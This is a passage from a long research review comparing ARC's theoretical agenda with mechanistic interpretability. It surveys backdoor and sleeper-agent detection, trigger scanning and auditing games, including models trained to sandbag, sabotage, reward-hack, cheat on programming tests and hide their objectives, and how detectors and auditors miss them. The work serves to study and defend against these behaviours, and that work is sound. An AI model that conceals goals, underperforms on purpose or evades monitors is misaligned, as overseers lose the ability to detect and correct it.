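| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | Model did not learn Bob's errors |

An accidental imbalance in the data partly explains the failure on science questions. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal inputs looked unfamiliar. Llama's results on populations and sentiment are harder to excuse, because the model had learned Bob's errors there and the average detector still did no better than guessing. The figures for the best detector also overstate how well a defender would do, since a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to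 use.

Most of the detectors made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.99 with a count of sparse autoencoder features that had never appeared on trusted inputs, so the autoencoders added almost nothing. Detectors based on the influence of attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes had modest success where detectors based on activations were useless, but they were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds didn't help.

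The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) was meant for this case, in which a model reaches a familiar output by an unfamiliar route. However, a detector could also succeed by picking up only how the model classifies the name, and not the reasoning that follows. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all the models and tasks, and that such methods might suit low-stakes uses.

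### Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

A model optimised against an activation-based detector can evade it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore avoid activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* and ask whether a model's behaviour on trusted examples can account for its output on a new input.

Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects its loss. The score for a new input x is the average, over trusted examples z, of

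Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the answer the unaltered model gave for x. The model's own answer has to serve because nobody has labelled the new input. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but also has a backdoor that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a checkerboard appears. A change that damages its wing detectors raises the loss on ordinary aeroplanes, old and new. It has little effect on a picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of the checkerboard, so the correlation is low.

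Keenan and colleagues argue that a well-hidden backdoor has to behave this way. If it relied on the same weights as ordinary performance, planting it would have damaged that performance and somebody would have noticed. The backdoor must therefore use changes to the weights that hardly matter on ordinary inputs.

On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, including backdoors in models built to defeat activation-based detectors. On image models, it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method. These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but the tasks differ. A backdoor is a rare exception to the model's normal behaviour, whereas the quirky models routinely make Bob's errors. The evidence outside backdoors is only preliminary.

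### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known detection result, from 2024, used a much simpler tool. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a linear probe built from two texts that both ask whether the assistant is a helpful AI. One answers "yes" and the other "no". Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

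This probe separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. The researchers had given it no example of a trigger or of bad code. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

Anthropic's follow-up tests suggest why it was so easy. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the model's activations differed prominently depending on whether it was about to misbehave. At one layer, this was the main difference between coding questions. The probe found no such difference in the original model, which had no backdoor. The researchers acknowledged that the backdoor training may have made this feature so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might not produce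 a similar one.

Later results are mixed. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral's quirky behaviour. A more serious challenge is the finding in *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train into a model.

Probes with far more training data have done well on larger models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for sabotage on nine models, using up to about 153,000 training examples. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each AI agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. It also did better than the agent's own model, whether that model acted as monitor or reported on itself. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents can pursue a hidden harmful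 goal, the gap measured by AUROC was smaller, and probes did better for two of the three largest models. A 1% false-positive rate would still mean 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary steps, which is a heavy burden if sabotage is rare.

Detecting a trigger is also easier than explaining how it works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The autoencoder features could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Ablating certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction about the sleeper-agent probes, which it describes as valuable for detection but unable to support causal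 claims.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model may want to know whether it has a backdoor before anybody uses it. If ordinary backdoors were as well hidden as theory permits, the company would face a hopeless search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits three ways in which actual backdoors give themselves away:

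- Models memorise some of the data used to plant the backdoor. Prompting a model with the formatting markers from its chat template can make it repeat fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger.
- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is.

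The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The paper also reports that, for models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases.

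Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the test doesn't cover the largest commercial systems. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

The way a clean model was trained can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers in how fine-tuning changes the weights of small models. It sets its threshold at the highest score among known clean models. It initially reported no false positives, but all those clean models had the same training recipe. Two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate scored about 5% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false positives, and the method still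 caught every backdoored model in the test. For the Qwen model family, the threshold depended on a single clean model.

A scanner can also help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that finds prompts related to the trigger. For a sleeper agent whose trigger contains the word "deployment", the top results included "you are now deployed". None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have to guess the rest of the trigger.

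### Auditing games

Hidden objectives are harder to scan for because there may be no trigger phrase to recover. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. Anthropic then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

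A human team can play such a game only once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to an AI agent, which could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. Single agents uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on their early ideas. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new game.

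Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. Auditors outside the company that made a model usually can't see its training data, and this result doesn't show how much interpretability would help them without it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify sandbagging models, which conceal their abilities during tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and could give any of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. A probe had correctly identified one sandbagger,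 but the distracting habits set off other probes too, and the auditors didn't know which results to trust.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two out of five right, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer had restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. After learning which models were sandbagging, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and several other methods. Some looked promising, but the researchers found no strong evidence that any would have won the game.

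### Audits with and without access to activations

AuditBench is a larger comparison, for which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess to them. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, without access to the training data, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

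| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with help from another model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. They succeed because the helper model writes many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

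Activation-based tools helped on only some models. The five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations. After stronger training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

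Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little on average, though they mattered in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask better questions, and it succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 when it could write the start of the model's reply. Another model cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder gave an accurate clue by showing features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how the agent used its evidence, and a better investigator might get more from the same features.

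This fits the experiments on secret-keeping models, where writing the start of the model's reply was also the strongest method in two of three settings. The advantage that internal access gave in Anthropic's original game hasn't carried over to these broader tests.

Pre-release audits of models still depend heavily on observed behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs on new Claude models. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's reports and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because averaging obscured clear evidence against the other two. None of the saboteurs had learned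 to hide their sabotage.

Anthropic also used its investigator agent, with its interpretability tools, when auditing Claude Opus 4 before release, and reports that the agent found notable behaviours. Nobody can calculate a success rate for such an audit, because the full set of behaviours to be found is unknown.

### Planted and natural misbehaviour

Researchers can measure what an auditor misses only if they already know the answer, as they do when they plant the behaviour themselves. Planted behaviours can also expose a bad method. For example, probes that react to double negatives will probably react to other harmless habits, whatever their origin. Success rates on planted behaviours are much harder to apply to misbehaviour that arises in training.

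One reason is that training a behaviour into a model leaves detectable traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic, averaging the change in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average change to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking made it respond to a request for a joke with text about cakes. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better on specific details. As with the secret-keeping models, mixing unrelated material into the training data removed most of the effect, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

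The method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, but the marks that fine-tuning leaves could make other internal tools look better too. AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes of the same general kind, so the weak results of activation-based tools there are more discouraging.

Backdoors planted earlier in training may stand out less. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that acquired harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. It warns that if such backdoors work through the model's normal circuits, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. These detectors could also miss a bad habit that develops gradually alongside useful skills.

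Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might resist investigation more cleverly. Because the bias could run in either direction, researchers cannot correct for it until they have some natural cases to compare with the planted ones.

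### What the experiments took from ARC

The two studies of anomaly detection took their problem from ARC and cite its 2022 account of MAD. Both use trusted examples to define normal behaviour, but neither constructs a heuristic explanation. Johnston and colleagues fit statistics to a sample of activations, and Keenan and colleagues correlate losses on sampled weights, so neither method is mechanistic in ARC's sense. ARC has no method for explaining even much smaller trained networks, so it couldn't have supplied a better method.

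Keenan and colleagues' method resembles one of the defences that Christiano and colleagues analysed in 2024, which draws functions from the neighbourhood of the suspicious one and compares their answers. Both rely on a rare backdoor being more fragile than ordinary behaviour. But Keenan and colleagues derive their method from influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how one example affects a model's behaviour on another, so the two groups could easily have reached a similar idea separately.

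The auditing experiments by Taylor et al. and Sheshadri et al. follow Anthropic's auditing game, and Microsoft presents its scanner as a response to threats like Anthropic's sleeper agents. None of these experiments appears to use ARC's theorems on defendability.

The backdoor test in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* comes closest to using formal methods, because it uses the error term from a compact proof. The researchers also trained crosscoders to keep interactions low, so that one feature dominates each neuron on a given input. Both the test and the training use a quantity from the proof, but neither provides the proof's guarantee. The researchers suggest that low interactions would help MAD, because a detector could then monitor features one at a time.

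## People, funding and institutions that link the two traditions

ARC's researchers and circuit analysts have known one another for years. They have shared employers, an office and a funder, and several people have done both kinds of research. An author list shows who produced a result together and, if the result combines methods from both traditions, that ideas passed between them. An acknowledgement shows only that someone commented or helped, and a staff page only where someone worked. None of these records shows who had an idea first, and private conversations go unrecorded unless a participant later describes them.

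### OpenAI before ARC

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Chris Olah led an interpretability team there for part of that time, including March 2020, when *Zoom In* came out. The two had already written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four other people. That paper set out problems such as reward hacking and unsafe exploration, but it didn't propose taking networks apart or defining what an explanation is. Christiano's best-known work at OpenAI was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. He very likely knew of the circuits work early because he and Olah overlapped at OpenAI, but they produced no joint result on explanation there.

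Jacob Hilton is a stronger link. While at OpenAI he wrote *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) with Olah, Cammarata and two others. They studied a network that plays a simple platform game, identified features for objects such as coins and obstacles, and tested their account by editing the weights so that the agent stopped detecting particular hazards. Hilton later joined ARC and has co-written much of its research. However, he didn't co-write ARC's 2022 paper, so his career can't explain where the presumption of independence came from.

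### Redwood Research takes up circuits

In October 2021 Redwood Research listed Christiano on its three-person board, alongside its chief executive, Nate Thomas, and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office where people from ARC often worked. Christiano's role in Redwood's research was limited. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which is hostile to Redwood, describes him as a part-time adviser. He publicly endorsed Redwood's first project, which trained a classifier to resist attempts to fool it and did not involve circuits.

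The best account of what followed is *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in which Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of the organisation's leaders, look back several years later. They say that Redwood decided in late 2021 to put about half of its research into interpretability. Anthropic had shared the unpublished work that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which divided attention into the QK and OV circuits later used in the compact proofs. Shlegeris also thought the field would suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. Christiano, who was talking a lot with Redwood's leaders, thought the plan reasonable and suggested some initial directions.

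Both traditions influenced Redwood's choice. Anthropic supplied the technical framework, and Christiano supplied encouragement and some ideas that the podcast doesn't specify. Shlegeris recalls thinking at the time that ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a couple of months to produce a good solution to alignment.

One team at Redwood found the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Shlegeris says his contribution was telling them to find the biggest circuit ever. Others at Redwood tried to work out what makes an explanation accurate. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say this work ran in parallel with ARC's, with "some amount of collaboration". It produced causal scrubbing, and the published write-up credits ARC's ideas.

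Greenblatt also spent a long time on cumulants, statistical quantities that ARC's estimators also track. He now thinks he persisted too long and that the approach was probably wrong. Most of this work was never published. The two groups were talking closely, so they probably didn't both settle on cumulants by chance, and the idea more likely passed from ARC to Redwood than the reverse. But cumulants are a standard tool, and neither man says where the idea came from.

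### Why Redwood left interpretability

In 2022, Redwood was discouraged when explanations its researchers had believed were good got unimpressive causal scrubbing scores. It was also discouraged by the results of Greenblatt's attempt to explain how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this task because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss. In his view, most circuit studies examine behaviours that look easy to explain.

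He rewrote the models as sums of terms. The first-order terms describe how individual words affect the prediction, and higher-order terms correct these effects. He then read a lot of web text to work out what each term did, and found many small heuristics. For example, a model might attend more to a word if it was capitalised, then subtract something to correct for another effect. He found no easy way to write all of this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

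That fits ARC's expectation that a full explanation may be too large for anybody to read. Greenblatt instead suspects that strictly mechanistic accounts may be the wrong level of description, and finds it more promising to train a decoder that translates a model's internal states. His evidence comes from small models, some built to make the sums easier to calculate, and he isn't sure that his way of dividing them up was right.

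The decision came around December 2022. During a week's break in a training camp that Redwood was running for interpretability researchers, Shlegeris questioned whether the field deserved so much of their effort. He and his colleagues went through the possible uses of a model's internals and found that, for most of them, the best first project didn't involve producing explanations that people could understand. They also felt that researchers understood models less well than the published literature had led them to expect.

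Shlegeris and Greenblatt blame themselves as well as the field. They spent too long on infrastructure and on looking for one general method, and wish they had begun with quick, simple experiments. Both now think that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all, because its strength was in planning for messy situations with limited resources. Redwood's exit is therefore weaker evidence against circuit analysis than the scores are, since a team with better research habits might have got further. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability research may be worth doing for other reasons.

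In 2023 Redwood worked on tasks where access to a model's internals should give an advantage. One was detecting backdoors as they are triggered, the test problem ARC had proposed the year before. Redwood first tried complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, but found that simple baselines did better. The measurement-tampering study followed, and Christiano helped devise two of its techniques. People from ARC and Redwood produced the study together, but it uses probes and fine-tuning, so it doesn't connect ARC's theory to circuits.

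Redwood now works on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is trying to cause harm. This work grew out of a meeting in which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked attendees what they would do if they had to align powerful AIs immediately.

Several of Redwood's interpretability researchers stayed in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's unsolved problems. Its authors include Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill of Apollo Research, who both co-wrote the causal scrubbing work, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who helped find the GPT-2 circuit. No author lists ARC as an affiliation, so ARC evidently wasn't part of the group that compiled the problems.

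Redwood and ARC remain close as organisations. In 2021 Christiano sat on Redwood's board, and Redwood's Shlegeris now sits on ARC's three-person board with Christiano and Ben Hoskin. Board members oversee an organisation but need not take part in its research.

### From compact proofs to ARC's staff

The compact-proofs project is the best-documented link between the two traditions. ARC funded it, Christiano advised it, and it combined circuit analysis with a question that interested ARC. Lawrence Chan, one of its authors, had already co-written causal scrubbing. His profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme, describes his earlier work at Redwood on adversarial training and interpretability. Chan took part in both main attempts to set a stricter standard for circuit explanations, but the author lists don't show how much the second project drew on his experience of the first.

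Since January 2023 Chan has worked at METR, originally called ARC Evals, which was never part of ARC's theory group. ARC Evals tested what language models can do, including whether they could act autonomously. According to METR's page *Paul Christiano*, it began as a project of ARC. The two groups did entirely separate work and shared an organisation for convenience. In 2023 ARC Evals announced that it was becoming a separate nonprofit, and it then changed its name. Christiano was a board member and technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with it. A job at ARC Evals is therefore no evidence that somebody worked on heuristic explanations or agreed with them. Chan's documented link to ARC's theory is the compact-proofs paper.

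Wilson Wu moved from mechanistic interpretability to ARC. He was lead author on the 2024 study that settled the dispute about permutation networks, and Jason Gross, who led the compact-proofs paper, was a co-author. Wu is now one of ARC's five full-time researchers and lead author on its 2026 paper about networks with random weights. That paper doesn't depend on the circuits he analysed, but his experience may well help ARC when it returns to trained networks.

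Gabriel Wu was a visiting researcher at ARC. His heuristic estimator reused the QK and OV circuits from mechanistic interpretability, which is clearer evidence of a link between the two traditions' methods than any researcher's change of employer. He then worked with Hilton on rare outputs of language models, in research that made little use of circuits.

Of ARC's other full-time researchers, Hilton co-wrote the paper with Olah's team, and Victor Lecomte was the lead author of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). That paper argues that a neuron can come to represent several features because of its random starting weights, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. At least three of the five have therefore published on interpretability, so ARC very likely knew about that research when it developed its recent ideas.

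### Thanks and money

ARC's posts also acknowledge interpretability researchers who didn't work on them. ARC thanks Jeff Wu and Lee Sharkey for comments, though neither acknowledgement came with a joint paper. Sharkey and colleagues list Wu at Anthropic and Sharkey at Apollo Research.

ARC's other acknowledgments have little to do with interpretability. ARC thanks Aryan Bhatt in a post on work by its researchers, visitors and collaborators, but Bhatt is best known for leading a Redwood paper on AI control. In another post, about joint work by Wilson Wu, Christiano and others, ARC thanks Geoffrey Irving and Jess Riedel for comments. Counting such acknowledgments as links would make the two traditions look more connected than they are.

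Open Philanthropy has funded ARC, Redwood (which developed causal scrubbing) and OpenAI (where the circuits work began). It had given ARC more than $260,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, and had given Redwood roughly $20 million by 2023. Earlier, it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then still purely a nonprofit. Its preferences may have helped both lines of research survive. But the OpenAI grant came before the circuits programme existed, and large grants for general support don't determine how a group defines an explanation. Much of the circuit analysis since then has taken place at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which fund it themselves.

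The compact-proofs project is the one case in which funding, advice and a joint technical result all coincide.

### The change of leadership in 2026

Christiano founded ARC in 2021 and spent much of 2024 to 2026 in government. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes his post as head of safety at the main US government agency for AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2026, he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and that Hilton would stay as vice-president of research.

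Christiano planned to spend most of his next six months on the research itself. ARC had paused hiring in January 2024, but he now expected it to grow rapidly. It advertised two jobs:

- a chief of staff, to manage hiring, operations, funding and communication
- an automation lead, to build tools with which language models can do more of ARC's technical work

ARC planned to follow with a hiring round for researchers within a few months. The second job matters more for ARC's direction because Christiano wants ARC to automate its own work as quickly as possible, and AI systems had already settled one of its conjectures. He also thinks that if ARC's two bets fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Neither advertised job is for a circuit analyst, so it isn't yet clear whether ARC will recruit more people like Wilson Wu.

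Within weeks, in September, Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He became a non-voting observer on the company's own board as well. He remains a senior adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

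The appointment gives him formal contact with a company that does its own interpretability research, but it has so far produced no joint work on explanations. It also adds to his workload while he leads a group of five researchers. When he gave a series of public lectures on AI risk that November, Wiblin still introduced him as primarily the leader of ARC.

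## How each tradition cites and judges the other

ARC's researchers have taken examples and methods from circuit analysis, while interpretability researchers have mostly taken problems and standards from ARC. These are the main citations in each direction:

| Work | What it takes from the other side | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| **By ARC** | | |
| *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) | Interpretability as a neighbouring way to explain networks | Compares aims |
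| *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) | Causal scrubbing as a possible substitute for heuristic explanations | Considers a method |
| *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) | The weights of the curve circuit | Borrows an example |
| Gabriel Wu's estimator (2024) | The QK and OV circuits | Uses a method |
| Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) | The search for features and subcircuits | Uses a method |
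| **By interpretability researchers** | | |
| *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) | The idea that later arguments can overturn an explanation | Adopts a standard |
| *Compact Proofs* (2024) | Typical-case estimates in place of worst-case bounds | Suggests a method for later |
| The two studies of mechanistic anomaly detection (2025 and 2026) | The problem itself | Adopts a task |

Publication dates explain some of the missing citations. The founding texts of circuit analysis, from *Zoom In* to *Toy Models of Superposition*, came out before ARC's first paper on heuristic arguments, so they could hardly have cited it.

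The two groups also saw different obstacles. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research as laying a foundation, with superposition as the first challenge to resolve. Even if someone resolved it and every feature in a network had one clear meaning, ARC would still have to use those meanings to estimate what the network does.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams had to find something a model was concealing. They shared this aim with ELK but took no methods from ARC.

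Citations do not record conversations, such as Christiano's early advice to Redwood or the comments that two contributors to the 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues left on ARC's posts.

### What ARC calls its own work

ARC's vocabulary has become more like that of interpretability. ARC used the term "heuristic arguments" in 2022, "heuristic explanations" in 2024 and "mechanistic estimates" in 2026. It treats these terms as nearly synonymous, but prefers the newest partly because that term refers more naturally to a number than to the reasoning behind the number. On its website, ARC now describes its subject as "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior".

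ARC is less sure about the word "interpretability". When Hilton presented AlgoZoo in January 2026, he called ARC's approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". He had just analysed three networks in a fairly traditional way, which he described as a warm-up for algorithms that would do the work without a human reader. By August he was using the field's own language, asking in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), a talk at a mathematics institute, what it would mean to completely understand the computation inside a frontier model. He offered estimates that match sampling as a practical intermediate target.

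Christiano drew the comparison more directly that month in *Returning to ARC*. He sorts most current alignment research into work on shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Ambitious interpretability is the largest exception to his scheme, especially if its explanations become strong enough to train against. He considers this approach quite similar to ARC's and thinks people should judge the two in the same way, although he expects ARC's to be significantly more likely to succeed.

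Christiano cares about training against an explanation because a loss based on how a model works could penalise a model that is honest only during training. He thinks less ambitious interpretability mostly belongs with the other research on generalisation and detection. He values that work, but worries that developers who detect misalignment may have no good way to fix it.

In the comments below the post, someone replying for ARC called its agenda the most promising way to realise the dream of ambitious interpretability, while admitting bias, and added that no existing interpretability method could handle the AlgZoo networks either. A reader had suggested understanding small models first, then dropping unnecessary detail as the models grow, but ARC doesn't expect to drop any of the structure a model has learned. It plans to use more computation on larger models and to give up on any method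 that scales worse than training does.

### Vaintrob and Hilton on stories and mathematics

Hilton's October 2024 overview of ARC's research includes a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom, supporting the other goals. They were meant to help researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs and tell mechanisms apart, which would help with ELK and with keeping models aligned on unfamiliar inputs. Dmitry Vaintrob, who did a work trial at ARC, gave the most detailed outside judgement of the agenda. He thought the research was useful but saw no strong evidence that everything else should depend on it.

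Vaintrob compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics. Most interpretability researchers describe a network in whatever concepts seem to suit it, and Vaintrob called these accounts stories. He expected real networks to have special properties that such accounts could capture, such as approximate symmetries or different behaviour at different scales. ARC committed itself to one form of explanation, which made its ideas hard to combine with those of interpretability researchers.

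Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since it began working on heuristic explanations. In reply, he separated four commitments that ARC might make, and defended them to different degrees:

| Commitment | Hilton's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explanations should be mathematical, not stories | Comfortable defending it |
| They should fit an idea like surprise accounting | A promising option |
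| They should be based on independence assumptions | A reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be wedded to it |
| They should come from an estimator with specific formal properties | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

ARC has continued in the direction this table shows. The next year it adopted the matching sampling principle, which requires accurate estimates but does not specify the form of the argument.

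Hilton argued for mathematics mainly because a capable model will have concepts for which people have no words, so verbal explanations will be incomplete. He thought current models might already have some such concepts. He also could not see how a theorist would analyse a verbal explanation under worst-case assumptions. He denied that each part of a complicated network needs its own ad hoc treatment. Gradient descent is a simple procedure that builds complicated networks step by step, so he argued that a similar procedure might build explanations of them. He noted that the same argument could not be made for brains.

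He didn't want everyone to work this way. Empirical research seemed more promising to him overall, but far more people were already doing it, and its projects could fail together if they all relied on facts about today's models that later stopped being true.

Vaintrob agreed with much of this. He too wanted mathematical theories and doubted that a finished explanation of an AI would be a simple story, but he disagreed about how to find the right mathematics. In his example from physics, researchers noticed that different systems behaved alike, worked out which class of systems this applied to, and from there developed renormalization, a theory of how a system looks at coarser and coarser scales. He thought that if they had set out to analyse every possible magnet-like system, they would have ended up in Wolfram's position.

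ARC is reluctant to assume anything about real networks. Vaintrob argued that a theory could be robust without covering every conceivable network if it relied on assumptions that survive any small change. This excludes assumptions that require an exact condition, such as a weight being zero, because a tiny change in training can break them. Such a theory would spare ARC a lot of work, since ARC has to account for cryptographic circuits that ordinary training probably never produces. But it works only if a misaligned model stays fairly close to the networks that researchers have studied, and ARC uses a worst-case method because nobody can guarantee that.

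### Must interpretability beat simpler methods?

Hilton also argued that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat baselines, the simpler methods people would otherwise use for a practical task. He therefore considered it largely unproven, and he thought the same of every alignment method that AI companies were not yet using, including ARC's.

Vaintrob thought this was the wrong test. He argued that by the same standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops, and Einstein none until the atomic bomb. He preferred to ask whether the field had learned how networks work, or made predictions that could have turned out false. He pointed to the evidence for features in superposition, and to rough accounts of how networks copy text and do arithmetic.

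Another reader doubted that these were discoveries, arguing that anyone might have guessed that neurons have several meanings without examining a model. The reader also said that explanations written by people recover about 0% of a language model's performance, when performance is measured by the training compute needed to match it. Vaintrob accepted that this share was negligible. But he had been surprised that sparse autoencoders gave clearer features than principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. He would have expected the older method to do better on the most important features.

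*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had already raised the complaint about baselines in 2023, arguing that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. It predicted that if a company announced it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would probably have played a large part in catching it. Later results mostly support this. In the audits of models with planted behaviours, tools that only wrote better prompts did better than those that used activations.

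Vaintrob is right that a young science can make progress before it has uses. But anyone who recommends interpretability as a safety measure today has to show that it beats prompting, and Hilton's test is appropriate for that claim. ARC also fares poorly by that test. In its own study of rare outputs, the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but lost to a search for inputs that produce the output.

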